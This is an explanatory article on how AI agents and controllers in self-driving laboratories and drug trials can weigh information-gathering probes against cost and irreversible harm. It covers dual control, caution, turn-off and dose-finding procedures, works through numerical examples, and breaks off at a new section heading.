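# Balancing probing and safe action for AI agents in scientific and medical settings

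## Actions that give information and cannot be undone

In medicine and laboratory science, the surest way to find out what an action does is often to take it. Doctors learn how people respond to a new drug by giving it to people, and chemists learn the yield of a reaction by running it. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing actions and observing what follows. When it controls experiments or treatment, it also has to act in order to learn, and some of the actions that would teach it most can waste material, break equipment or injure a patient. A *probe* is an action that an agent takes at least partly to get information. Balancing probing and safe action means deciding which probes are worth the risk and which ones the agent should not make at all.

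Suppose six patients in the first human trial of a drug have taken 20 milligrams a day without a serious side effect, and a doctor must decide whether to give the seventh the same dose or 40 milligrams. The higher dose might treat the disease better, and it would show how a person responds to that amount, which nobody knows yet, but it might also destroy the patient's liver.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the company connected its language model GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's AI system with a robotic laboratory. The goal was to improve the yield of a difficult form of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen and that chemists use to make drug molecules. The first round of experiments identified a promising additive, an oxidant called TEMPO. The system could use the next round to run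 more reactions with TEMPO or to test related compounds that might work as well or not at all. It proposed experiments that included the related compounds, and one of these, much cheaper than TEMPO, worked almost as well.

In both decisions, taking the action is also how its effect is measured. Earlier evidence helps only to a limited extent. *Step 3*, the US Food and Drug Administration's guide to clinical research, warns that laboratory and animal work cannot replace studies of the drug in people.

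### The parts of the decision

Control theory and statistics share a vocabulary for choices of this kind. The *state* is the set of facts that determine what happens next, such as the patient's organs and their sensitivity to the drug, or the contents of a reaction vessel and the chemistry that governs them. An *action* changes the state. An *observation*, such as a blood test or a yield, gives partial evidence about it. Because much of the state is hidden, the agent works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over what it does not know, and *updates* it after each observation. The standard method is Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies the probability of each possibility by how probable the observed result would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the numbers so they add up to 1.

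Suppose the doctor gives equal odds to two possibilities: 40 milligrams causes serious toxicity in one patient in ten, or in one patient in two. The seventh patient's chance of serious toxicity at that dose is the average of the two rates, 30%. If the patient avoids serious toxicity, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to 64% (0.45 divided by 0.70). If serious toxicity occurs, that probability falls from 50% to 17% (0.05 divided by 0.30). The doctor therefore learns more when the patient is harmed, because serious toxicity shifts the probability more than twice as far as a safe outcome does.

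A *cost* is whatever an action uses up or damages. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every belief the agent could hold, for example "raise the dose once the probability of the milder possibility passes 80%". *Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best under the current belief. *Exploration* means taking an action that looks worse, or less certain, because the result may improve later choices. A single action can do both. The doctor may choose the 40-milligram dose both because they expect it to help this patient and because they want to learn what it does.

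### What the phases of a drug trial are for

Drug developers have long dealt with this problem by exposing a few people first and more people later. According to the FDA, Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients and last several months. Researchers start from animal data and adjust the dose to find out how much of the drug the body can tolerate and what its acute side effects are. Cancer drug trials recruit patients with that type of cancer instead of healthy volunteers.

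About 70% of drugs go on to phase II, in which up to several hundred people with the disease take the drug for several months to two years. These studies are still too small to establish that the drug works, but they add safety data and help researchers frame the questions for phase III. About a third of the drugs that enter phase II go on to phase III, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Phase III tests whether the drug benefits a particular population and supplies most of the safety data.

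The number of participants matters because small trials are likely to miss rare harm. A side effect that affects one person in a thousand has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once among 100 people who take the drug, and about a 95% chance among 3,000. Harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a six-month study of any size. A clean phase I result is therefore good evidence only about toxicity that is common and appears early.

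The same arithmetic applies to laboratory agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that one cannot estimate rare hazards from a handful of successful laboratory demonstrations.

### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robotic system for early drug discovery, and breaks the cycle into steps. The software uses a representation of current knowledge to select an experiment, then translates the experiment into a protocol that the machines can execute. The machines carry out the protocol and collect data. The software analyses the data and updates its model, and the cycle begins again.

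A task with food colouring shows the whole cycle at small scale. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix red, yellow and blue dye with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres, until the mixture absorbed light in the same way as a target mixture. Each campaign allowed 48 attempts and took about four hours. The state, which the software does not know at the start, is how the four volumes determine absorbance. The action is a choice of volumes, and the observation is absorbance at three wavelengths.

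Qin and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the next mixture. Bayesian optimisation, the usual method in such laboratories, fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result for each untried mixture, with an uncertainty, and a formula uses these to select the mixture with the largest expected improvement. In this experiment, the method began with 12 random mixtures to provide initial data. The alternative was an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5. It first tried equal volumes of all four liquids, then each liquid alone, then fitted curves to the results and made small adjustments near the best mixture. Nobody had told the agent to explore first and exploit later, and the prompt did not disclose that the task concerned colour.

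The agent matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 attempts. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 attempts for the first two and failed on the third. Each method had only one campaign per target, so the comparison is suggestive at most. It does show the agent exploring sensibly in a setting where a wrong guess wastes only five minutes and some coloured water.

A language-model agent can also plan a series of steps, call tools such as databases, code and instruments, and interpret results that are not a single number, all of which an optimiser leaves to people. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on a plate of 28 wells, which held six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four controls. The agent had to find the well that produced the most of a particular dye. Consumption of the starting material was a poor guide, since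 some oxidants used up nearly all of it and made little dye. The agent had to read mass spectra and light-absorption data, decide whether a signal came from the dye, and notice when a sample had failed to reach the instrument. In a later simulation that replayed the recorded data, it measured the best well at about its seventh injection into the instrument, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

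Such projects have become faster during 2026. The OpenAI project took three months from first prompt to expert review. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that a later collaboration between Google's Gemini 4 and Maria took 31 days from conceiving a new chemical process to validating it. In the OpenAI project, the system generated and ranked thousands of proposals, but chemists still chose four of the highest-ranking ones for the laboratory.

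Connecting a language model to instruments can also make its errors more harmful. King observes that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

### Four kinds of cost

The most visible things an experiment uses up are money and time. One reaction in a robotic laboratory costs little, but the OpenAI project ran 10,080 of them. In an earlier project, GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory. OpenAI noted in describing it that reagents become the limiting expense once a laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team needs for dozens. The project was meant to reduce that expense and, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, it cut the cost of producing a gram of protein by 40%.

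A probe can also consume a sample. Each well on Liu and colleagues' plate held 0.2 millilitres, every injection used some of it, and there was only one well for each condition. Two of the 28 wells yielded no usable data. The chemists could have prepared those mixtures again from ordinary reagents, but a pathologist who uses up a piece of tumour taken before a patient's treatment cannot replace it, because that tissue no longer exists anywhere else.

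Some probes cause damage that people can repair. Laboratory robots drop vials, collide with racks and try to draw liquid without a pipette tip. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that detects a missing tip or a wrong liquid level, interrupts the task and lets the robot try again. Google's laboratory agent uses software that keeps a digital copy of the workbench and checks for collisions, empty draws and mismatched containers before it sends a command to the robot, according to a Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang (张), 2026). When prevention fails, someone has to fix the robot, and in some laboratories students do this remotely (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

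An *irreversible action* causes harm or a loss of options that no later action can repair. Examples include causing a patient's liver failure, blindness or death, and losing a tumour sample. Lee and colleagues list gas leaks, contamination and explosions among the hazards of unattended laboratory experiments, along with the ejection of solution when a robot handles strong reducing agents. An explosion may wreck a spectrometer, which the laboratory can replace, but it may also burn someone nearby and leave permanent injuries.

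A probe that takes little money or time can still carry large risks. Raising the seventh patient's dose from 20 to 40 milligrams takes one more tablet and the same blood tests. It may be the cheapest experiment in the drug's development, yet the doctor believes it has a 30% chance of causing serious harm. Another animal study would cost far more and take several months, but would put no patient at risk. A robot can also change a solvent for almost nothing, but the chemists on the OpenAI project ruled out one common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, because they feared it would react with the stronger oxidants. At the least, this would have spoiled the comparison, and some mixtures of oxidants and organic solvents are dangerous. An agent that considered only reagents and time would have had no reason to avoid this solvent.

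### How much a probe is worth, and what should limit it

One way to combine these considerations is to add them up. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives such a rule for self-driving laboratories. The agent chooses the experiment $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[U(y,a)] + \eta\, I(\omega; Y_a \mid D_t) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Cost}(a) - \kappa\, \mathrm{Risk}(a).$$

The first term is how useful the agent expects the result $y$ itself to be, for instance because it is a high yield. In the second term, $I$ measures how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the unknown facts $\omega$ on average, given the data $D_t$ so far. The last two terms subtract the cost and the risk. Someone has to choose the weights $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$, which set how much these quantities count relative to one another.

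In the formula, the worth of a probe is contained in $\eta$. Reducing uncertainty, even by a large amount, is useful only if it can improve later decisions. A blood test that could not alter any later treatment has no value for the doctor's decisions, however much it reveals. The *value of information* is the expected gain in later decisions from learning something before making them. It depends on how many decisions are still to come and how much better they could be. Feldbaum's theory of *dual control* addresses this problem by choosing actions that serve the present goal and also improve knowledge for later ones. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) describes the resulting controllers as combining control actions with probing actions.

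Even with a good answer to that question, we would still need to decide what limits should bind the agent however valuable it thinks the probe is. As long as $\kappa$ in the formula is finite, a large enough expected gain in information will outweigh any given risk, including a risk to someone's life or a risk of entering a *trap*, a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached. The agent also estimates both the gain and the risk from its own belief, which may be wrong. In a screen for the protein myoglobin, Google's agent judged one molecule to be an improvement. Zhang reports that a control experiment then showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent was able to change its design rules and do better in the next round because the mistake had harmed nothing important.

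Both fields already use limits that do not depend on the experimenter's own estimate. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory, a person must approve the measurement method, the number of injections and the permitted wells before the agent starts. In the United States, the FDA has 30 days to review a drug trial application before testing in people begins. If participants would face unreasonable or significant risk, it can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study even when the developer believes the knowledge would be worth the risk.

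## How dual control weighs a probe against its cost

The doctor choosing the seventh patient's dose must weigh possible harm to that patient against better-informed choices for later patients. Dual control puts both into one sum. Feldbaum (1960) introduced the idea in *Dual control theory. I* and posed the problem of designing the best controller of this kind. *Dual control theory. II*, from the same year, derived a general algorithm for it.

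### The belief as part of the state

Dual control treats the belief about unknown facts as part of the state. When a doctor does not know what a new drug does, raising the dose changes both the patient's body and the doctor's belief about the drug, so the calculation has to follow both. A thermostat can choose its action from the temperature alone because its designers know what the heater does.

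The tool for this is the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed for decisions made in sequence:

$$V_t(p) = \min_u \big\{\, \mathbb{E}[c(x,u) \mid p] + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(p') \mid p, u] \,\big\}.$$

Here $p$ is the belief at time $t$, $u$ is the action, $x$ is the hidden state, and $c$ is the cost of taking that action in that state. The first expectation is the immediate cost. The action also produces an observation, which updates the belief to $p'$, and $V_{t+1}(p')$ is the lowest expected cost of all later steps.

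The calculation starts at the last decision and works backwards. Nothing follows the last decision, so the best action for each possible belief is the one with the lowest immediate cost. The calculation then uses those costs to work out the decision before it, and so on back to the first. To evaluate an action, it finds the best response to each result that might follow and averages the costs. This accounts for the value of information, because the best response can differ from one result to another. Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, shows that the best controller therefore has to allow for future observations as well as past ones.

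Solving the equation is rarely feasible. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, attribute the difficulty to alternating between minimising over actions and averaging over results. Both steps must be repeated for every belief the controller might reach, and the number of beliefs grows very quickly. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, solved a problem with one unknown number, where a mean and a variance describe the whole belief. Their grid had 9,801 beliefs, and they compared 401 actions at each. Bar-Shalom discusses a guidance problem with nine uncertain quantities. Describing a belief about them takes nine means and 45 variances and covariances, so a grid with only ten values for each would contain $10^{54}$ beliefs.

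### Certainty equivalence, caution and the dual effect

The exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so engineers use simpler rules. *Certainty equivalence* means acting as if the current best estimate were true. *Caution* means acting less strongly because the effect of the action is uncertain. A controller that follows either rule may learn from its actions, but it does not choose them in order to learn.

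Certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the estimate of a system's state were correct, is sometimes the best possible policy. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) reviews the standard case where this holds. The controller cannot see the state exactly, but the system's parameters are known, it responds linearly to its inputs, the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and costs are quadratic.

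This is because no action in such a system changes how much the controller will know later. An action has a *dual effect* when it changes future uncertainty as well as the state. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a small example. A sensor measures a position whose variance before the measurement is 2. If the sensor is equally accurate everywhere, the controller learns as much by staying at 0 as by moving to 2. If the sensor's noise variance is instead 1 plus the square of the position, the choice of action affects how much the controller learns. Staying at 0 reduces the variance to 0.67, while moving to 2 reduces it only to 1.43.

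In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem stating that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if actions cannot change the variance of the estimation error. Corva notes that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in one half of the proof and gave a counterexample in which actions do change the variance but certainty equivalence is still optimal. The other half still holds, so there is no reason to probe when actions cannot affect uncertainty.

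Drug doses and chemical reactions usually have a dual effect. A dose of zero reveals nothing about how a patient responds to the drug, and a larger dose generally reveals more than a tiny one.

### An example with one unknown number

Suppose a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by $y = bu + e$, where $u$ is the dose, $b$ is the unknown effect of one unit of the drug, and $e$ is random noise with variance 1. The doctor wants a fall of 1, in some convenient unit, and the cost is the squared distance from that target. The doctor's belief about $b$ has mean 1 and variance 1. Leaving out the noise, which adds the same cost whatever the dose, the expected cost is

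$$(u-1)^2 + u^2.$$

The first part is the squared distance between the expected result and the target. The second part comes from uncertainty about $b$ and grows with the dose.

Certainty equivalence sets $b$ to 1, which gives $u = 1$ and an expected cost of 1. Caution minimises the whole expression, which gives $u = 0.5$ and an expected cost of 0.5. The cautious dose is clearly better for this patient at this moment, but it reveals less about $b$. The variance of $b$ after the observation is $1/(1+u^2)$, which is 0.5 after the larger dose and 0.8 after the smaller one.

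To quantify the difference, suppose the estimate of $b$ stays at 1 and the doctor doses cautiously from then on. Each later dose then has a cost of $P/(1+P) = 1/(2+u^2)$, where $P$ is the remaining variance.

| First dose | Cost now | Variance afterwards | Total with one later dose | Total with ten later doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (cautious) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 4.94 |
| 1.0 (certainty-equivalent) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 4.33 |

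The larger dose adds 0.5 to the loss now and reduces the loss on each later dose by 0.11, so it lowers the total loss if at least five doses follow. With ten later doses, the best first dose is about 1.05, and with twenty it is about 1.4, well above the certainty-equivalent dose. At 1.4, the controller deliberately overshoots the expected target to learn more.

The example leaves out, among other things, what the doctor learns from the later doses, which helps a doctor who started cautiously catch up. If we include this learning but still hold the estimate at 1, the ten-dose totals become about 3.01 for the larger first dose and 3.14 for the smaller one. The larger dose is still better, but by much less.

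The estimate of $b$ would also move. For models of this type, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson prove that the squared mean plus the variance has the same expected value after an observation as before it, whatever the action. So when the larger dose cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5, the new estimate varies around the old one with a variance of 0.5. The doctor could easily get an estimate of 0.3 or 1.7, and a full solution would average over these cases. The squared cost also treats an overdose as no worse than an equally large underdose, which is false for many drugs.

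In this example, the patient who takes the larger dose also benefits from the knowledge, but in a first human trial, the seventh patient takes the risk and later patients receive most of the benefit. The Bellman equation adds up the costs without regard to who bears them, so any rule about how much one patient may risk for others has to be set separately.

### Splitting the cost into three parts

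Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, found a way to see caution and probing separately in problems that they could not solve exactly. They start from a planned course of later actions, calculated as if there were no uncertainty. They then approximate how the expected cost changes when the system departs from that course. The cost of an action becomes the sum

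$$J(u) = J_D(u) + J_C(u) + J_P(u).$$

$J_D$ is the deterministic part, the cost if every estimate were correct. $J_C$ is the caution part. It covers uncertainty that the present action cannot remove but can make more or less expensive, as a larger dose does in the example. $J_P$ is the probing part. It covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions, and it has the form

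$$J_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \operatorname{tr}(A_j \Sigma_j).$$

$\Sigma_j$ is the uncertainty remaining at step $j$, and $A_j$ measures how much that uncertainty raises later costs. The trace, tr, adds up the weighted terms. Reducing $\Sigma_j$ lowers the cost more when $A_j$ is larger, so Bar-Shalom and Tse treat $A_j$ as an approximate value of future information.

They tested the method on a system with two decisions and an unknown gain, like $b$ above. In their first case, the deterministic part of the cost was lowest at an input of 2.53. As the input increased, the caution part rose steeply and the probing part fell only gently, so the method chose 1.33. An extensive search by simulation put the true optimum at 1.63.

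Across seven cases with 10,000 simulated runs each, certainty equivalence exceeded the optimal cost by 5% to 37%. A cautious controller, which allowed for present uncertainty but not for future observations, came within half a percent of the optimum in five cases and within 5% in a sixth. The new method was about 1% to 13% above the optimum and did worse than the cautious controller in all six of these cases. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that there was "no superiority between the algorithms".

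The remaining case shows the benefit of the extra calculation. The best initial guess was a gain of zero, meaning that the input had no effect. Certainty equivalence and caution both set the input to zero, which gave no information about the gain and led to a cost of 24.10. The new method set the input to 2.40. This was more probing than optimal, but it reduced the cost to 18.70, against an optimum of 17.60.

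These experiments left only one decision after the first, so there was little chance to use what was learned. Bar-Shalom's guidance problem had 20 steps and six unknown parameters, penalized control effort only lightly, and counted only how close the system came to its target at the end. The probing part made up about 80% of the estimated cost. In 20 simulated runs, the controller that planned for learning improved on certainty equivalence by around 85%, which is a large effect, though from few runs. In one economic model of the United States, by contrast, the caution part dominated and probing hardly mattered. In another, the deterministic part dominated and certainty equivalence was nearly optimal.

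Probing was valuable in the guidance problem partly because early errors did almost no harm. A laboratory looking for one good recipe is in a similar position because it can discard failed reactions. In medicine, patients bear the consequences of every step, so an equally long horizon does not justify as much probing.

### When caution stops the learning

A cautious controller can limit its actions so much that it stops learning. Control theorists call this *turn-off*, as in the title of Wittenmark (1971), *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

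In the drug example, with an estimate of 1 and a variance of $P$, the cautious dose is $1/(1+P)$. If the variance is 9 instead of 1, the dose falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This dose barely affects the blood pressure, so the observation is almost all noise and the variance only falls from 9 to about 8.3. A dose of 1 would have reduced it to 0.9.

If $b$ is constant, the cautious doctor will still learn it eventually. But suppose the patient's response drifts as the disease changes, and this drift adds 1 to the variance between one dose and the next. The variance is then 9.3 at the next visit, so the doctor gives an even smaller dose and learns even less from the observation. Ritschel (2026) concludes in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* that cautious control suits systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but not systems that change over time.

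Turn-off leaves the patient untreated, and the doctor never finds out which dose would have worked. It is easy to mistake for safety because the controller makes no drastic changes. Designs that always take the action that looks best can also stop learning, for different reasons.

Simple remedies in Ritschel's lectures include setting a minimum input size, limiting the uncertainty, and adding a small random signal to the controller's output. All of these make the controller learn something, but none involves comparing the benefit of learning with its drawbacks. If the input is a drug that might be toxic, a minimum dose could also harm the patient.

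### Paying a bonus for information

Many approximate dual controllers start from the cautious controller and add to the cost function a term that depends on the quality of the estimates. Wittenmark points out that this term must depend on the action about to be chosen, since otherwise it cannot affect the choice. The formula for self-driving laboratories includes a bonus of this kind, the expected reduction in uncertainty multiplied by the weight $\eta$.

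In the drug example, the doctor would minimise

$$(u-1)^2 + u^2 + \frac{\rho}{1+u^2},$$

where the last term charges for the variance that remains and $\rho$ sets the price. With $\rho = 1$ the best dose is 0.66, with $\rho = 4$ it is 1, and with $\rho = 10$ it is about 1.35. The bonus produces probing without any calculation over future steps, which is its great advantage. But someone has to choose $\rho$, and that choice largely determines how much the controller probes.

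In the example, $\rho$ stands for the total cost that one unit of remaining variance adds to later doses. Under the earlier simplification, near a dose of 1, that unit adds about 0.44 to the cost of each later dose, so a reasonable value of $\rho$ is about 0.44 for one later dose and 4.4 for ten. A designer who uses the same $\rho$ in every situation is in effect assuming the same number of future decisions each time.

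The form of the bonus also affects the dose. One version in Ritschel's lectures adds a reward for the ratio of the old uncertainty to the new one. In the drug example, this gives a dose of $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the weight on the reward. A weight of 0.5 doubles the certainty-equivalent dose, and a weight of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. As the weight approaches 1, the dose grows without limit, because the reward rises with the square of the dose just as the cost does. Setting the weight too high in a hospital could therefore kill a patient.

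Some designs do not need a separate exploration bonus. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) describes a controller that tries to reach a system's best operating condition without knowing what it is. The expected squared distance from this unknown optimum is the sum of two terms, the distance between the predicted output and the current best guess of the optimum, and the remaining uncertainty about the optimum. Minimising the sum makes the controller explore without anyone having to choose how to weight the two terms. However, the calculation looks only one step ahead, so it does not account for how many decisions the controller has left.

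### Looking a few steps ahead

Another approach keeps the Bellman equation but shortens its planning horizon. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that a controller that considers only the next cost does not probe, because its calculation includes no later decision that information could improve. A horizon of two steps is enough to produce probing.

Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, solved a two-step problem by hand. The ideal input is $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown number with estimate $m$ and variance $P$. They found that the best first input minimises

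$$u^2 + 2mu + \frac{P}{1+Pu^2}.$$

The first two terms favour the certainty-equivalent input, $-m$. The last term, the variance remaining at the second step, favours large inputs of either sign.

Under this formula, the controller probes when the certainty-equivalent input would provide little information about $\theta$. For example, if the estimate is 0.1 and the variance is 2, the certainty-equivalent input is $-0.1$, which would leave the variance almost unchanged. The two-step solution is about $-0.76$, which reduces the variance to 0.93. If the estimate is 5, the certainty-equivalent input is $-5$, which is already large enough to allow an accurate estimate of $\theta$, so the two-step solution is almost identical.

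Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson found the same pattern in their numerical solution over an unlimited number of steps, where each step's cost counted half as much as the previous step's. The optimal input differed from the certainty-equivalent one only where the estimate was small and the variance was large.

For longer problems, a controller can solve the two-step problem, carry out the first action, update its belief and solve a new two-step problem. Wang, Colin and colleagues compared this method over ten steps with certainty equivalence and several common exploration methods, including Thompson sampling, which draws a possible value from the belief and acts as if it were true. The two-step method did well, but they warn that no approximate method is sure to beat the others over long horizons. A two-step plan counts a probe's benefit to only one later decision, so it can undervalue knowledge that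 would help with many.

### Dual model predictive control

*Model predictive control* is a common way to run industrial processes and vehicles. At each moment the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again with new measurements. Ordinary versions treat the model as given, while a *dual* version also predicts how each plan would change the controller's uncertainty.

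*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) applied this to a simulated car that has to merge into a lane or cross a junction without traffic lights. The car can estimate how aggressive the other driver is by edging forward and observing the response. The paper defines *clarity* as $1/(1+P)$, where $P$ is the variance of the belief about the driver. Clarity is near 0 when the variance is high and near 1 when it is low. The planner adds a penalty equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the average *residual ambiguity*, which is 1 minus clarity, over its plan. The penalty shrinks as the variance falls, so nobody has to program when probing stops.

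They prove a limit on what the car will pay. Let $\rho_k$ be the residual ambiguity now. Compared with the best plan that ignores information, the chosen plan raises the other costs by at most

$$\lambda \rho_k + \epsilon_k,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the error of the numerical solver. The argument is short. In their model, uncertainty about the driver never increases, so the penalty can never exceed $\lambda\rho_k$. Seeking information can therefore save at most that amount on the penalty, and the planner will not pay more than it saves. With a weight of 10, an ambiguity of 0.5 limits the extra cost to 5, and an ambiguity of 0.1 limits it to 1, apart from solver error.

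This property is useful for an agent that experiments on people, but it limits a cost that includes safety. The planner can breach its safety margin by accepting a penalty, so it can use some of the allowance on a less safe manoeuvre. Doubling $\lambda$, which the designer chooses, also doubles the allowance. The proof assumes that the driver's character stays fixed during the encounter. The corresponding assumption would fail for a patient whose response to a drug changes during treatment.

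The car also keeps a larger safety margin when it knows less. The margin applies to the average of the worst 5% of predicted outcomes, so rare disasters count more than in an ordinary average. In 2,880 simulated runs, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu compared the full design with versions missing some of its parts. The certainty-equivalent version collided in 5.6% of its runs, and a version that sought information without adjusting its margins collided in 2.1%. The full design collided in 0.9% and completed the manoeuvre most often, in 92.9% of runs.

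A version that kept fixed safety margins had the fewest collisions, 0.5%, but it was also the slowest, averaging 7.9 seconds compared with 5.6 for the full design. Probing made the car faster and more successful than fixed margins did, but not safer. The full design had six collisions in 500 lane merges, compared with seven for the best rival controller, and seven at the junction, compared with eight. Chance could easily produce differences this small. All the tests were simulations with two vehicles. Another option is to put a separate safety check around the probing, such as the formal "gatekeeper" that *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) cites.

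### Does a bonus pay for useless knowledge?

A common objection to information bonuses is that they keep rewarding knowledge after it stops helping with the task, as the drug example shows. Suppose the doctor uses $\rho = 4$, which is about right with ten doses to come, and keeps it for the final dose. With this bonus, the doctor still chooses a dose of 1, which has an expected cost of 1, compared with 0.5 for the cautious dose. The patient bears the extra expected cost for information that nobody will use. The Bellman equation avoids this mistake because at the last decision there is no later cost for the information to reduce.

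A bonus that shrinks to almost nothing as the agent becomes certain, as in the driving controller, answers only part of the objection, because an agent can be very uncertain about something that no longer matters. Once the other car has let the agent through, the other driver's character makes no difference to the manoeuvre, yet the ambiguity penalty in the planner's formula is as large as before. If some action could still reduce that penalty, the planner would have a reason to take it.

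The same problem arises when a bonus rewards learning facts that don't matter. A chemistry agent rewarded for reducing uncertainty about every reaction condition could use its last samples on mixtures with hopeless yields, because it may know least about those. Bar-Shalom and Tse's probing term handles this better because $A_j$ weights each uncertainty by its effect on later costs, so a fact with no effect gets no weight.

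A designer who uses a bonus can copy both features by lowering its weight as fewer decisions remain and by rewarding only knowledge that could change one of the remaining decisions. Both adjustments require estimating what the information will be worth later, which is the calculation the bonus was meant to make unnecessary.

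## Why always taking the apparently best action can stop learning

An agent could forgo an information bonus, always take the action that looks best, and learn from whatever follows. Many drug trials work roughly this way, giving each new patient the dose that the results so far suggest is right. This seems the fairest way to treat that patient, and it still produces data. Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011), in *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, call these "best intention" designs. In control theory's terms, the designs repeat certainty equivalence at every step. They can settle permanently on a wrong dose, and enrolling more patients does not always help.

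### Choosing measurements in order to learn

In *sequential experimental design*, after each result, the experimenter chooses the next measurement to reduce uncertainty about a stated quantity rather than to get the best immediate outcome. The main criteria for choosing measurements differ in which quantity they target.

Suppose the response to a dose $x$ follows a straight line, $y = \alpha + \beta x + e$, where the noise $e$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Measurements at doses $x_1, \dots, x_n$ produce the information matrix

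$$M = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_i \\ x_i & x_i^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its inverse, $M^{-1}$, holds the variances and covariance of the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A *D-optimal* design chooses the doses that achieve

$$\max \det M,$$

which makes the region of plausible values for all the parameters together as small as possible. A *c-optimal* design achieves

$$\min\; c^{\mathsf T} M^{-1} c,$$

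where the vector $c$ picks out one combination of the parameters, such as the average response at a particular dose. It makes the variance of that one estimate as small as possible.

*Expected information gain* applies to any belief $p$, whether or not the model is a straight line:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\big[H(p_y)\big].$$

Here $p_y$ is the belief after result $y$, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a belief is. The best measurement therefore removes the most uncertainty on average. The doctor with the seventh patient gave equal odds to two toxicity rates, which is one bit of uncertainty. Giving the 40-milligram dose would remove about 0.15 bits on average.

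None of these criteria accounts for harm. When the model is a straight line, the D-optimal choice is always the dose with the most uncertain predicted response, which lies at one end of the permitted range. The design therefore alternates between the lowest and highest doses, however toxic the highest is.

### The Robbins–Monro procedure

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the dose at which the average response equals a target $y^*$, without assuming a particular shape for the curve. Their procedure changes the dose after each result:

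$$x_{n+1} = x_n - a_n (y_n - y^*).$$

A response above the target lowers the next dose, and a response below it raises the next dose. The step sizes $a_n$ shrink as the trial goes on, for example as $1/n$, and must satisfy

$$\sum a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum a_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the procedure reach the right dose however far away it starts, and the second makes the noise average out. Robbins and Monro proved that, for bounded responses, the procedure converges to the right dose if the average response never falls as the dose increases and is rising at that dose.

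The method also works when each result is only a yes or no. Suppose the target is a dose that causes serious toxicity in one patient in three, and $a_n$ is $30/n$ milligrams. If the tenth patient has serious toxicity, the next dose falls by 2 milligrams, and otherwise it rises by 1 milligram. By the hundredth patient, the changes shrink to 0.2 and 0.1 milligrams. Decreases are twice as large as increases, so they balance only at a dose where one patient in three has serious toxicity.

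The choice of constant affects how fast the procedure converges. Lai and Yuan (2021), in *Stochastic Approximation*, explain that the best step size is $1/(n\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the slope of the curve at the target. For a straight line, this turns the procedure into

$$x_{n+1} = \bar{x}_n - \frac{\bar{y}_n - y^*}{\beta},$$

where $\bar{x}_n$ and $\bar{y}_n$ are the average dose and response so far. What looks like a rule that uses only the latest result therefore uses all the data. A wrong constant does limited damage. By the formula that Lai and Yuan give, using half the true slope, or one and a half times the true slope, increases the long-run variance of the dose by a third.

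### Replacing the slope with a running estimate

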